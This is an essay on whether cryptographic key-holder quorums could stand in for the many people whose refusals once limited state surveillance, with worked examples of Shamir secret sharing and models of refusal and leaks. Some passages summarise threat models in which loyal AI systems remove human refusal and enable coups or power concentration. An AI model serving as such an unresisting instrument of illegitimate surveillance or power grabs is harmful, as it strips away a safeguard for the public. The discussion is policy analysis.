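# Can a Few Key Holders Replace the Many People Surveillance Once Needed?

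## The two checks and what AI changes

Surveillance is the organised watching of people by an authority, which gathers information about them, interprets it and uses it to decide how to treat them. Police forces, intelligence services and tax offices all do this, mostly under laws that set out when they may. For most of history, the labour required limited how many people an authority could watch. Somebody had to open the letters, sit in the car outside the house, type up the phone calls and file the index cards. A ruler who wanted to watch more people had to find more watchers, and any of them might refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist.

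That restraint is the many-hands check. Power that needs many people's cooperation is limited by the chance that any of them will refuse, delay or leak. AI systems can do at least some of the work those people did, so the check may be weakening. One suggested substitute is for the state to lock its surveillance system with cryptography, so that nobody could widen it without the agreement of a quorum, several people who each hold a piece of a secret key. It remains an open question whether a handful of key holders can restrain a government as thousands of employees once could.

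### Surveillance as a chain of work

Surveillance involves roughly five steps: collecting information, sifting it, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. Real agencies blur these steps, but separating them shows where people used to be needed.

Collection required the most varied group of people. Telephone engineers attached the taps, postal workers set letters aside, plain-clothes officers followed people and informants reported on their neighbours. Many of them did not work for the agency. An engineer could insist on seeing a warrant first, and an informant who liked his neighbour could report nothing suspicious.

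Most of what an agency collects is useless, so clerks, typists and translators had to sift it. Few of them could stop an operation, since a supervisor could hand the file to someone else, but they controlled how quickly the work got done. A backlog protects people, even unintentionally, because the agency can't use a recording against anyone until someone has transcribed it. A clerk filing cards on ten thousand protesters also knows how big the programme is, which an officer working a single case may not.

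Analysts and case officers then turned the sifted material into a judgement about a person. Their main opportunity was to soften that judgement. One analyst might record a remark as a threat and another might record it as a joke, and the case could proceed differently as a result. Supervisors, prosecutors and judges decided what to do next, and their jobs included refusing. Finally, police officers, border guards and officials who cancelled permits carried out the decisions. They met the target face to face, and a refusal at that point was hard to hide.

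Some of these forms of resistance have more effect than others. A clerk who refuses usually delays the agency by a morning, but a judge can end a case by refusing. A single person can leak from almost anywhere in the chain, as long as they have seen enough to have something to reveal.

### The argument from many hands

The French jurist Étienne de La Boétie applied this idea to spying in the early 1550s. In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, he argued that a tyrant has only two eyes of his own, so his subjects must supply the rest of the eyes he spies with, and that he is powerless if they stop.

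AI gives the ruler another means of surveillance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its general-access Claude AI models to behave. It argues that people who tried to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. This need was a check on power, because when enough people refused to go along with something clearly illegitimate, it became difficult or impossible. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of the people whose cooperation was needed. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to count itself among these "many hands" and refuse too.

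Two words in that argument, "clearly" and "enough", matter a good deal for surveillance. Soldiers ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd know what they are being asked to do, but a clerk ordered to match a list of phone numbers against a list of names can't tell from the order what it is for, and may have matched a hundred innocent lists that month. Nobody knows in advance how many refusals are enough, and the number surely differs between a coup, which needs soldiers on one particular night, and a monitoring programme, which can wait for replacements.

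Nine months earlier, the research organisation Forethought had described the mechanism in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper is mainly about how a small group could take over a state, but it also discusses elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, and it separates two effects of AI that are easily confused. The first is that AI would increase a government's capacity. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them to the limit, including for wider surveillance and selective prosecution of opponents. The second is that AI would make orders harder to resist. Government employees have discretion in how they carry out an order, and they can refuse it or blow the whistle if they think it illegitimate. Replacing them with loyal AI systems would remove this source of resistance.

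Either effect can occur without the other. An agency might keep all its principled employees and still watch fifty times as many people, because software has made each employee fifty times as productive. Or it might stay small and expensive while replacing the few people who used to object. A substitute for the many-hands check therefore has to both limit how many people an agency can watch and preserve a way to object.

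Forethought assumes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, meaning systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, and eventually robots that can replace soldiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has something similar in mind in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In a sentence from the essay that Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, he writes that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their orders. Amodei's company also published the constitution, so the two shouldn't count as independent sources. Surveillance probably needs much less capable AI than Forethought or Amodei describes. Transcribing calls, matching faces and summarising messages are office work, and a system can be good at them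 without being able to plan a coup. If so, the many-hands check on watching people could weaken well before the check on shooting them. How much of this work AI has already taken over is an empirical question.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of the argument that needs neither a plotter nor a sudden leap in capability. It points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff the police, the intelligence services and the military. This constrains governments in two ways. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Automation weakens both constraints while making surveillance larger and more accurate. Nobody has to intend this result. States adopt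 AI systems because rivals do, because the systems save money, and because an AI system under firm control doesn't build a power base or refuse on grounds of conscience.

Kulveit and colleagues also concede that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. The discretion that lets a decent official soften a cruel order also lets a corrupt one sell a file and a lazy one ignore a real threat. Nobody designed the many-hands check, and it restrained lawful and useful surveillance along with the abusive kind.

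La Boétie, the oldest theorist of this check, saw a worse problem later in the same discourse. He argues that four or five people, rather than the guards, keep a tyrant in power. About six have his ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more hold their posts through the six hundred, until millions have some stake in the arrangement. On this account, any of the many people a tyrant relies on could refuse, but most don't, because someone just above them has given them a reason to comply. This is capture, which means gaining control of the people who could say no, whether by appointment, payment, pressure, law or (where there are keys) theft. If a few people can steer thousands, then counting heads overstates how many independent chances of refusal there are, and the same doubt applies to a group of five.

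### What a quorum is and where it sits

A quorum is a fixed group of key holders, a set number of whom must consent before a protected action can happen. Cryptographers call this a *t*-of-*n* threshold, meaning that any *t* of the *n* holders can authorize the action but fewer than *t* cannot. Each holder has a key share, a piece of the secret key that reveals nothing about the key by itself.

The same two numbers determine how many holders it takes to stop an action. An action that needs *t* consents from *n* holders fails once fewer than *t* are willing to consent. The smallest number of refusals that can cause this, called the blocking group, is *n* − *t* + 1. With three of five, the blocking group is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so two objectors can't stop the action. With four of five, it is two. With five of five, any single holder can veto the action, and a single lost key also blocks it.

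Joint approval is familiar even without cryptography, and Forethought recommends it for military AI. Its two suggestions for keeping one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons match the two checks compared here. The first preserves many hands by keeping the existing chain of command, with junior officers each controlling a small group of machines, so a general who wants a large force has to go through them. The second is a quorum in organisational form. A large group of machines acts as a unit, but several people must approve its orders before they take effect, perhaps with more people for bigger changes of objective and a court that can veto unlawful ones. Cryptography would keep the system locked if the approvals don't come, whereas a written rule depends on the operators' willingness to follow it.

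A quorum of key holders usually controls one step in the surveillance chain. Its consent might be required to decrypt stored messages, which is part of collection, or to add names to a watch list, which is part of deciding. The staff of an old-fashioned agency worked at every step and dealt with the programme every working day, whereas key holders deal with it when a request arrives. After they consent, sifting, interpreting and acting can go ahead without them, unless the system is designed to return the matter to them.

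So a great deal depends on the scope of a consent, meaning how much one approval unlocks, which could be one record, one person for thirty days, or a whole population with no end date. Two systems with the same three-of-five threshold can differ greatly in what the three have approved. The most important approvals are those for an expansion of monitoring, meaning any step that lets a system watch more people, take in more kinds of data or serve more purposes.

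### One request, two agencies

Suppose an agency runs an AI monitor on 200 named suspects. The monitor takes in their messages, phone locations and camera images, and flags contacts that look suspicious. After a large protest, the director wants to extend it to everyone who attended. No list of attendees exists, so the agency would first have to build one from location records and street cameras. That list would include some people who only live on the route or were walking home.

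In the first version, the extension needs 3,000 staff to request records from phone companies, match faces, read messages, write assessments and knock on doors. Few of them see the whole plan, but many can tell that something big has started, and some will have had a sister or a friend in the crowd. The director only needs most of them to keep coming to work, enthusiastic or not. No fixed number of refusals stops the programme, because one leaked memo might end it even when fifty resignations might have no effect.

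In the second version, software does that work and the extension needs almost no new staff. The monitor is locked to its 200 names, and five people hold shares of the key that would unlock it. The director sends them one request. If any three consent, the monitor covers the whole crowd; otherwise it stays at 200.

The figures are invented, and the two agencies are the ends of a range, since an agency with a quorum would still employ some people. The example deliberately doesn't specify who chose the five, what they learn from the request about the people on the list, or whether the two who are outvoted may say so in public. Actual designs differ on these points.

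The two versions can be compared on five criteria, but more of each is not necessarily better. Friction that protects a protester also slows the search for a kidnapper, and voters might be unable to correct a check that is impossible to capture.

| Criterion | Meaning | How one could observe it in the protest case |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The time, money and effort that each act of surveillance costs whoever orders it | Add up the staff hours, the spending and the days between the director's order and the first usable file, then divide by the number of people watched |
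| Scale | How far the restraint grows as the number of people watched grows | Compare how many people must cooperate to watch 200 suspects with how many must cooperate to watch the whole crowd |
| Moral engagement | The degree to which those who take part see what is done to whom and feel responsible for it | Ask the staff or the key holders what they knew about the individuals on the list, and whose decision they thought it was |
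| Visibility | The chance that abuse becomes known to people outside the group that orders it | Count those outside the director's circle who know about the extension and can prove it, and record how long comparable abuses took to reach a court, a legislature or a newspaper |
| Capture | How easily someone can gain control of enough holders or overseers | Work out how many people the director would have to replace, pay, threaten or rob, and who has the power to appoint and dismiss them |

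## What a threshold scheme proves and what it leaves open

In the second agency of the protest example, any three of the five holders could unlock the monitor, but no two could. Cryptographers can prove this, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. The proof is only about numbers, though, and whether the lock restrains a government also depends on the five holders themselves.

### Splitting a key into shares

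Suppose eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, because each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock. Each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, took this puzzle from a combinatorics textbook and replaced the padlocks with an algebraic scheme.

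His method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, just as two points determine a straight line. The secret is the number where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three holders can work out the parabola and find the secret, but two cannot, because many parabolas pass through their two points.

Take a 3-of-5 scheme in which the secret is 7. The person who sets it up, called the dealer, picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes

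f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Holder 1 receives f(1), which is 12. The formula gives 21 for holder 2, which leaves a remainder of 4. Holders 3, 4 and 5 get 34, 51 and 72, which leave 0, 0 and 4. The five shares are therefore 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4. Once the dealer has computed them, the dealer should destroy the formula. Some holders have the same number, but this does no harm because their shares are at different positions on the curve.

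To recover the secret, holders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by fixed weights and add up the results. The weights depend only on the holders' positions, so they needn't be secret:

- Holder 1: (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3
- Holder 2: (1 × 3) / ((1 − 2) × (3 − 2)) = −3
- Holder 3: (1 × 2) / ((1 − 3) × (2 − 3)) = 1

The sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. A different trio has different weights but gets the same answer. For holders 3, 4 and 5, the weights are 10, −15 and 6, which again give a sum of 24 and a remainder of 7.

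If holders 1 and 2 meet without a third, their shares contribute 3 × 12 − 3 × 4, which is 7 modulo 17, so they know that the secret is 7 plus holder 3's share, modulo 17. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different secret. A share of 1 would make the secret 8, while a share of 10 would make it 0. In the second case, the dealer's formula would have been 5x + 7x², which also gives 12 and 4 at the first two positions. Exactly one formula fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the dealer was equally likely to have picked any of them, so the two holders know no more about the secret than a stranger does.

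A stranger could still guess right one time in 17, but a real key has dozens of digits, so a guess would almost never succeed. The argument doesn't depend on the speed of the attacker's computer, so no future machine will invalidate it. It does depend on using remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic with positive coefficients, a share of 12 at position 1 would reveal that the secret is less than 12.

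### Using the key without assembling it

Splitting a key protects it in storage, but it may still be exposed when it is used. Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. If someone has altered the device to keep a copy, whoever has that copy can sign later cheques without the executives' approval.

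Later work removed the need to reassemble the key in order to use it. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes secret sharing, which protects a key in storage, from threshold cryptography, in which the holders compute with their separate shares and combine only the results.

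Threshold decryption shows how this works. In ElGamal encryption, a common system, each encrypted message comes with a number *c*, different every time, and reading the message requires *c* raised to the power of the secret key. With the toy key that is *c*⁷. Holders 1, 2 and 3 each raise *c* to the power of their own share and send back *c*¹², *c*⁴ and *c*⁰. Whoever collects the replies applies the same weights as before, this time as powers:

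(*c*¹²)³ × (*c*⁴)⁻³ × (*c*⁰)¹ = *c*²⁴

The system uses numbers whose powers repeat every 17 steps, so *c*²⁴ equals *c*⁷, which opens the message without anyone having seen the 7. The result can't open any other message, because each message has its own *c* and needs three new replies.

The security of this step does depend on the eavesdropper's computing power. Someone who sees *c*¹² must be unable to work back to 12. Working back is easy with small numbers but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for today's computers with large ones. A big enough quantum computer could do it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) notes that NIST plans to disallow its standardized signature and encryption schemes that are vulnerable to quantum computers by 2035.

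Threshold signing works on the same principle. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for threshold schemes, defines a threshold signature as a digital signature that any large enough group can produce jointly and a smaller group cannot. A quorum could use threshold signing to control the monitor's target list, because the software would load new names only with a valid signature.

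A threshold scheme gives stronger protection when the holders' keys decrypt messages than when they sign watch lists. If the messages exist only in encrypted form, the director can't read them without a quorum of holders, however much authority he has over the building and its staff. A missing signature stops only software that checks for one, and whoever runs the servers might install a version that doesn't check. A quorum that signs watch lists therefore depends on the engineers to keep the check in place.

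Either kind of scheme also needs a way to create the key shares. A dealer who creates the key knows all of it and could keep a copy. With distributed key generation, the holders instead create their shares together, and no one ever has the whole key. Barbaraci and colleagues consider this more secure but more complex.

### Who can act and who can block

The number of holders needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to *n* + 1. With five holders the total is six, so each additional holder required to act reduces the number needed to block by one.

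| Consents needed to act (*t*) | Refusals needed to block (*n* − *t* + 1) | Stolen shares that reveal nothing (*t* − 1) | Lost shares the system survives (*n* − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Cryptographers describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between safety and availability. A low threshold keeps the system usable when holders die, travel or lose their keys, and a high one keeps it safe when thieves or traitors get hold of shares. Requiring three of five shares is a compromise. It fits the pattern Shamir recommends for storing keys, *n* = 2*t* − 1, because the owner can lose nearly half the shares and still recover the key, while an attacker with nearly half of them learns nothing.

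The middle row is discouraging for a holder who objects on principle, because in a 3-of-5 scheme even two objectors cannot stop the other three. Their refusal may also leave no trace. The schemes NIST is looking for produce output that works like the output of an ordinary single-key system, so a valid signature need not show who took part or whether anyone declined. In the past, a clerk who refused at least left a gap in the work that a supervisor had to fill.

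Giving everyone a veto solves that problem, but Shamir warned that it can paralyse the group, even though he thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". A paralysed monitor can't expand beyond its 200 names, and the public may accept that limit only until a child goes missing. An agency that fears being locked out in an emergency therefore has an honest reason to ask for a low threshold, but the same threshold will apply to requests about a protest.

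Adding holders doesn't necessarily help. Brandão and colleagues caution that more shares give an attacker more places to attack, and that a higher threshold doesn't directly mean higher security. Suppose a government answers its critics by increasing the number of key holders from five to twenty but still requires only three consents. The number who must refuse in order to block a request rises from 3 to 18, and the number of trios that could approve one rises from 10 to 1,140, so the director can look for three who will agree. Requiring eleven consents would lower the number needed to block a request to ten, but would mean finding eleven people at short notice.

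Mathematically, a quorum can be much larger than a committee. Brandão and Peralta define a category for schemes with more than 1,024 parties, though a scheme that is practical for five may not be for a thousand. In tests with Thetacrypt, Barbaraci and colleagues found that the choice of cryptography largely determined the running time in small groups, while network delays mattered more in larger ones. If the key holders are people, waiting for them to respond would presumably take the most time. The proof doesn't establish how likely they are to consent.

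### Outside the proof

Brandão and Peralta write that a threshold scheme stays secure as long as the number of corrupted parties does not exceed a set limit. In a 3-of-5 scheme, that limit is two. The proof assumes that the limit is not exceeded. If all five holders work for one ministry, and the minister can dismiss any of them, a single instruction may corrupt all five in an afternoon. The theorem would still be true, but its condition would no longer hold. The holders' independence has to come from arrangements outside the scheme, such as different employers, separate sources of funding or protected terms of office.

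The number of shares a scheme requires can be larger than the number of people who must agree. Shamir points out that a scheme can give some members more weight by giving them more shares. In his example, the company president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so a rule of "three shares" lets the president sign alone. A member of the public who heard only that the monitor needs three consents might easily assume that three people must agree.

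The proof also doesn't depend on whether the holders understand what they approve. In threshold decryption, a holder receives the number *c* and returns another number. Both look random, whether the message belongs to a kidnapper or a journalist. Somebody has to attach a description to the request, and the holders have to trust that it matches the number. Barbaraci and colleagues leave this to the surrounding application, which is responsible for giving the cryptographic service valid inputs. Brandão and Peralta describe a way of signing in which the signers never see the message, because each receives only a share of its digital fingerprint. That can be useful for a time-stamping service that shouldn't read its customers' documents. If it were used for a watch list, five people could approve the list without being able to read it.

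Replacing holders is a weak point. Any three holders in the worked example can pool their shares, reconstruct the formula and calculate f(6), which is 12. They can then give that share to a sixth person without asking the other two. A holder who leaves also still knows the old share. Shamir's remedy is to issue new shares of the same secret from a new formula. If the new formula is 7 + 8x + 3x², the first three holders receive 1, 1 and 7, and these still give 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 7. Combining the first holder's old share, 12, with the other two holders' new shares fails, because 3 × 12 − 3 × 1 + 7 is 40, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17, not 7.

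Refreshing shares limits what a thief can collect over time. Brandão and colleagues note that it assumes the holders erase their old shares. In a surveillance quorum, whoever decides who receives the new shares can also replace a stubborn holder with a friendly one. The scheme will work just as well afterwards, so someone can capture the quorum through appointments without breaking any code.

The encryption also protects only the copy it is applied to. A phone company that gives the agency an encrypted set of call records usually still has the readable originals, because it needs them for billing. And once the holders have agreed to decrypt something, the result is an ordinary file. The agency can copy it, search it again next year for another purpose or pass it to a foreign partner, and the holders won't know unless someone tells them. A design can delay decryption, for instance by keeping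 results encrypted through several stages of analysis. After the final decryption, limits on how the agency uses the file depend on law, record-keeping and the agency's own staff.

### How much one consent unlocks

In key escrow, third parties store keys or shares of keys so that data can be decrypted later. Proposals differ greatly in how much a single consent covers.

If the quorum rebuilds a master key for one legitimate case and hands it over, the agency can read everyone's messages from then on without asking the holders again. Threshold decryption avoids handing over the key, but the holders could still approve a request that covers a whole country. *A Key Escrow System with Warrant Bounds* (Lenstra, Winkler and Yacobi, 1995) instead proposes a system that limits what a warrant opens to a particular period and to either one named person or the traffic between two people.

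A simple way to build such limits is to use a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Each person has a secret key, and the function combines it with the date to produce a key for that day. The holders release the day's key and keep the personal one. An agency with a thirty-day warrant for one suspect receives thirty keys, which don't work for any other day or person.

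Limits of this kind restore some of the many-hands check, under which watching more people took more work. With a master key, one approval is enough to watch 200 suspects or the whole crowd. With keys limited by person, watching a crowd of 4,000 takes 4,000 approvals, or 120,000 if the holders release a month's keys day by day. That slows an agency down only if a person considers each request. A holder who sets a computer to approve every request with the right case number has in effect given a single broad approval again.

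### A protocol that needs every agency

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) builds scope limits into a search itself. It starts from an FBI investigation of a series of bank robberies. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks when they were robbed, compared the sets and found one phone that had been at all three, which belonged to one of the robbers. The FBI had also received the records of nearly 150,000 other people, and Segal and colleagues could not establish whether it kept those numbers, investigated any of them further or shared them with other agencies.

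In their system, several government agencies hold separate keys. Their tests use three agencies, which they match to the three branches of government. A phone company ignores a request unless every agency has signed it, so the quorum is all of them and any one can block a request.

Each warrant specifies a target's phone number, a distance and a cap on contacts. Distance 1 covers people who exchanged calls or texts with the target, distance 2 adds their contacts, and so on. If the average person has 30 contacts, distance 2 reaches about 900 people and distance 3 about 27,000, so raising the distance by one makes the search about thirty times as wide. The cap keeps the search from passing through numbers that many people call. Without it, if the target phoned a popular pizza place, everyone else who phoned it would be within distance 2.

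The phone companies return the numbers they find in encrypted form, locked with all the agencies' keys. The agencies then compare this set with another, perhaps phones that were near a crime scene. For this they need to find matches without reading the numbers, and the method is ingenious:

1. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption, which is randomized, so that the same phone number looks different each time it appears.
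2. The agency replaces that layer with a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code.
3. When every agency has done this, identical codes reveal which entries appear in all the sets, although nobody yet knows whose they are.
4. If the number of matches looks reasonable, the agencies use their temporary keys to decrypt those entries and no others.

Between the third and fourth steps, any agency that finds the list far too long can delete its temporary key. The names then stay hidden until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant. This feature could also help in the protest case, since holders who can see that a request covers 4,100 people are better able to object than holders who see only a case number. Each phone company also learns which of its customers' numbers went into the encrypted set, though Segal and colleagues describe a variant that would hide this from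 the companies.

A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers ran in under two minutes, and comparing sets with 150,000 entries in total took 10.5 minutes. Segal and colleagues offer these figures as evidence that protecting privacy need not delay an investigation. The figures are also evidence that the cryptography itself hardly slows a search, so any delay would have to come from the people who decide whether to sign.

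The protection rests on assumptions that Segal and colleagues state. All parties must follow the protocol, even if they are curious about what they see, and no phone company may collude with an agency. They concede that if all the agencies collude, the protection is gone and the government is again without meaningful accountability for its surveillance. They argue that phone companies have no business reason to cheat and would risk legal action if they did. That seems fair where courts are independent, but a company that needs the government's goodwill to renew its licence may weigh the risks differently, and it has the readable records on its own computers.

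### NIST's threshold project in 2026

Segal and colleagues wrote a research prototype. An agency that wanted to deploy a quorum would probably look for approved standards first, but NIST, whose cryptographic standards US federal agencies use, has no finished standard for threshold schemes. In January 2026, NIST published a call by Brandão and Peralta for teams of cryptographers to submit schemes with full specifications, open-source code and test results. NIST aims to collect reference material for public analysis, which may lead to recommendations later.

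Teams must first present a preview of their plans. NIST lists 26 written previews in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third. The third round's talks run from 30 September to 13 October 2026. Many of the previews are for threshold signatures, including types meant to resist quantum computers, and others cover decryption and joint key generation. NIST originally set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete packages and planned an initial report for about 2027, but it now plans to confirm the package deadlines only after the third round.

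The call requires submitters to prove security against corrupted parties who actively break the rules. For an adaptive attacker, who chooses whom to corrupt next based on what has happened so far, it requests only a technical argument, because full proofs can be very hard to obtain. A government looking for a third consent would behave adaptively. It could ask the most agreeable holder first, see who refuses, and then press whoever seems most likely to give way.

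Brandão and Peralta's baseline also assumes that the parties already know who they all are. A scheme may include a preliminary stage in which the parties agree on who is taking part, but that problem may lie outside the call's scope. An agency adopting a finished scheme would still have to decide who appoints the key holders and who can remove them.

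## Simple models of refusal, leaks and capture

The proof behind a threshold scheme covers what happens once three of five holders consent, but not how often they will. Simple probability models show how that frequency depends on the holders' judgement, their independence and the director's power over them. Inputs without a named source are invented for illustration, so the comparisons matter more than any single percentage.

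### Refusal by five holders

Suppose the director's request to monitor the whole protest crowd is one that a well-informed, impartial person would reject. Each of the five holders consents anyway with probability 0.2, perhaps because the covering letter is persuasive or the holder is in a hurry. Assume also that they decide independently, so that one holder's answer gives no clue to another's. Three or more can consent in these ways:

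- Exactly three consent: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- Exactly four consent: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- All five consent: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The total is about 5.8%. A single holder would let the request through 20% of the time, so the group is much more reliable than any one member.

But the director can reword the request and ask again. If the holders judge each version afresh, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%. This probably overstates his chances, since holders may well remember a request they have already refused. Requiring four consents would cut the chance to 0.7% for one attempt and 6.5% for ten.

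Appointing loyalists helps the director more than persistence does. The next table gives the chance that a single bad request succeeds when some holders are loyalists who always consent and each of the others consents with probability 0.2.

| Loyalists among the five | Three consents needed | Four consents needed | Five consents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 18% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
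| 2 | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 36% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With two loyalists, a 3-of-5 quorum still has an independent majority, yet the director's chances are already about even. A third makes success certain.

### Leaks

One person may be enough to expose the monitor, although stopping it takes three refusals. Suppose each person who works on the extension has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With 3,000 staff, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%, in a year and 95% over ten years. With five key holders, it is about 0.05% in a year and 0.5% over ten years.

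For a leak to be as likely as it was with the full staff, each holder would need a yearly chance of leaking of about 5.8%, nearly 600 times the clerk's. Holders may be somewhat more likely to leak than clerks, because they see the request itself, while a clerk may see only a list of phone numbers. But whoever appoints the holders will probably look for discreet people. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is high when betraying a secret does the betrayer little harm and brings large rewards. On this view, a government could lower the leak rate with longer prison sentences for leakers, or raise it by giving them legal protection.

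Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, tried to estimate leak rates from real cases. He wanted to know whether a hoax such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. His model assumes that the conspirators try to keep quiet, that any one leak exposes them and that outsiders never find out on their own. If each of *N* people has a yearly chance *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a year is

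φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Grimes treats φ as the average number of exposures per year, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

For the 3,000 staff, this gives 23% in the first year, a little below the 26% from the direct calculation. The gap is wider for very large groups. Since φ can't exceed 1, even a conspiracy of a billion people would have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

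Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated *p* from that.

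| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He deliberately counted too many people, including the NSA's entire staff, because a larger group lowers the estimated leak rate per person. Even at the lowest of the three rates, a conspiracy can have at most 1,257 members if its risk of exposure is to stay below 5% for ten years. For a century, the limit is 125. By the same arithmetic, the risk for five key holders would stay below 5% for about 2,500 years.

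The protest agency's estimated risk depends heavily on the rate chosen. On the direct calculation, the chance of a leak from its 3,000 staff would be 1.2% a year at the lowest rate and 52% at the highest.

### What is wrong with the leak rate

Five weeks after the paper appeared, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016). His original formula works only if the number of conspirators stays constant. If the group shrinks as its members die, the formula gives a falling probability that the secret has already come out, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the yearly rate as it changes. For a one-off event whose participants gradually die, the risk of exposure within ten years now exceeds 5% when the group is larger than about 1,328 people, compared with around 650 in the original paper. The results for groups of constant size didn't change.

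In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the corrected formula to growing groups. He reused his lowest leak rate but counted time in weeks, which raised the maximum of φ from one exposure a year to one a week. A plot involving 714,000 drug-company employees reached a 95% chance of exposure after 3.17 years in the 2016 paper, while one involving 886,640 reached it after 45 weeks in the 2021 paper. The second group is only a quarter larger, so most of the difference comes from the change of unit, which hardly matters for an agency of 3,000.

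Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises two more basic objections. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so a leak rate based on exposed cases may be too high. Grimes concedes that this is possible but thinks his other choices more than offset it. Hagen also thinks the cases are too different to share a model, since the Tuskegee researchers, unlike most conspirators, published their work in medical journals.

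Hagen also objects that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets, which pushes the estimate the other way. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the leak rate among those who knew would be a hundred times Grimes's figure. One leak is not always enough, either. Other insiders had raised the alarm about the NSA with little effect before Edward Snowden supplied documents.

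These objections make any absolute figure doubtful, but they affect the comparison between the two checks less. If everyone has the same low leak rate, 3,000 informed people are up to 600 times as likely as five to produce a leak, almost regardless of the rate. The number of informed people matters much more. If the director divides the work so that only 100 of the 3,000 understand its purpose, the yearly chance of a leak falls from 26% to 1%. One advantage of the five holders here is that a holder who keeps a copy of the request has proof.

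### Reading time

A holder who spends three minutes on each request can read 160 in an eight-hour day. Suppose each request covers one person, three of the five holders must read it, and they share the work evenly. Together they can approve at most 5 × 160 / 3, or about 267 people a day. The crowd of 4,000 would take them 15 working days. In a year of 250 working days they could approve about 67,000 people, so a population of ten million would take them 150 years.

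This limit disappears if a single consent covers everyone on a list. Three holders who each read the request for three minutes spend nine minutes in total, whether the list has 4,000 names or ten million. Adding more holders doesn't restore the limit. Even with a separate request for each name, ten holders would get through twice as many requests as five if the threshold stayed at three.

The old agency might have taken 30 working days to process the crowd with its 3,000 staff, so on these figures the holders would delay the director half as long. The staff would put in 90,000 working days, while the holders would need 75 between them. That difference in expense would matter to a director with a limited budget long before the delay did. The delay also depends on the holders actually reading the requests, since a holder who spends ten seconds on each can get through 2,880 in a day.

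### Replacing people who refuse

Suppose 300 of the 3,000 staff refuse to work on the extension. If nobody replaces them, the other 2,700 need about 33 days instead of 30. If the agency fills the vacancies after ten days, the work finishes on day 31. Even if half the staff refuse and nobody replaces them, the work still finishes in 60 days.

When interchangeable staff refuse, the work slows in proportion to how many refuse, but it rarely stops. A refusal by someone harder to replace, such as the only engineer who understands an old telephone exchange, has more effect. If software can take over a refuser's work the same afternoon, the refusal causes almost no delay.

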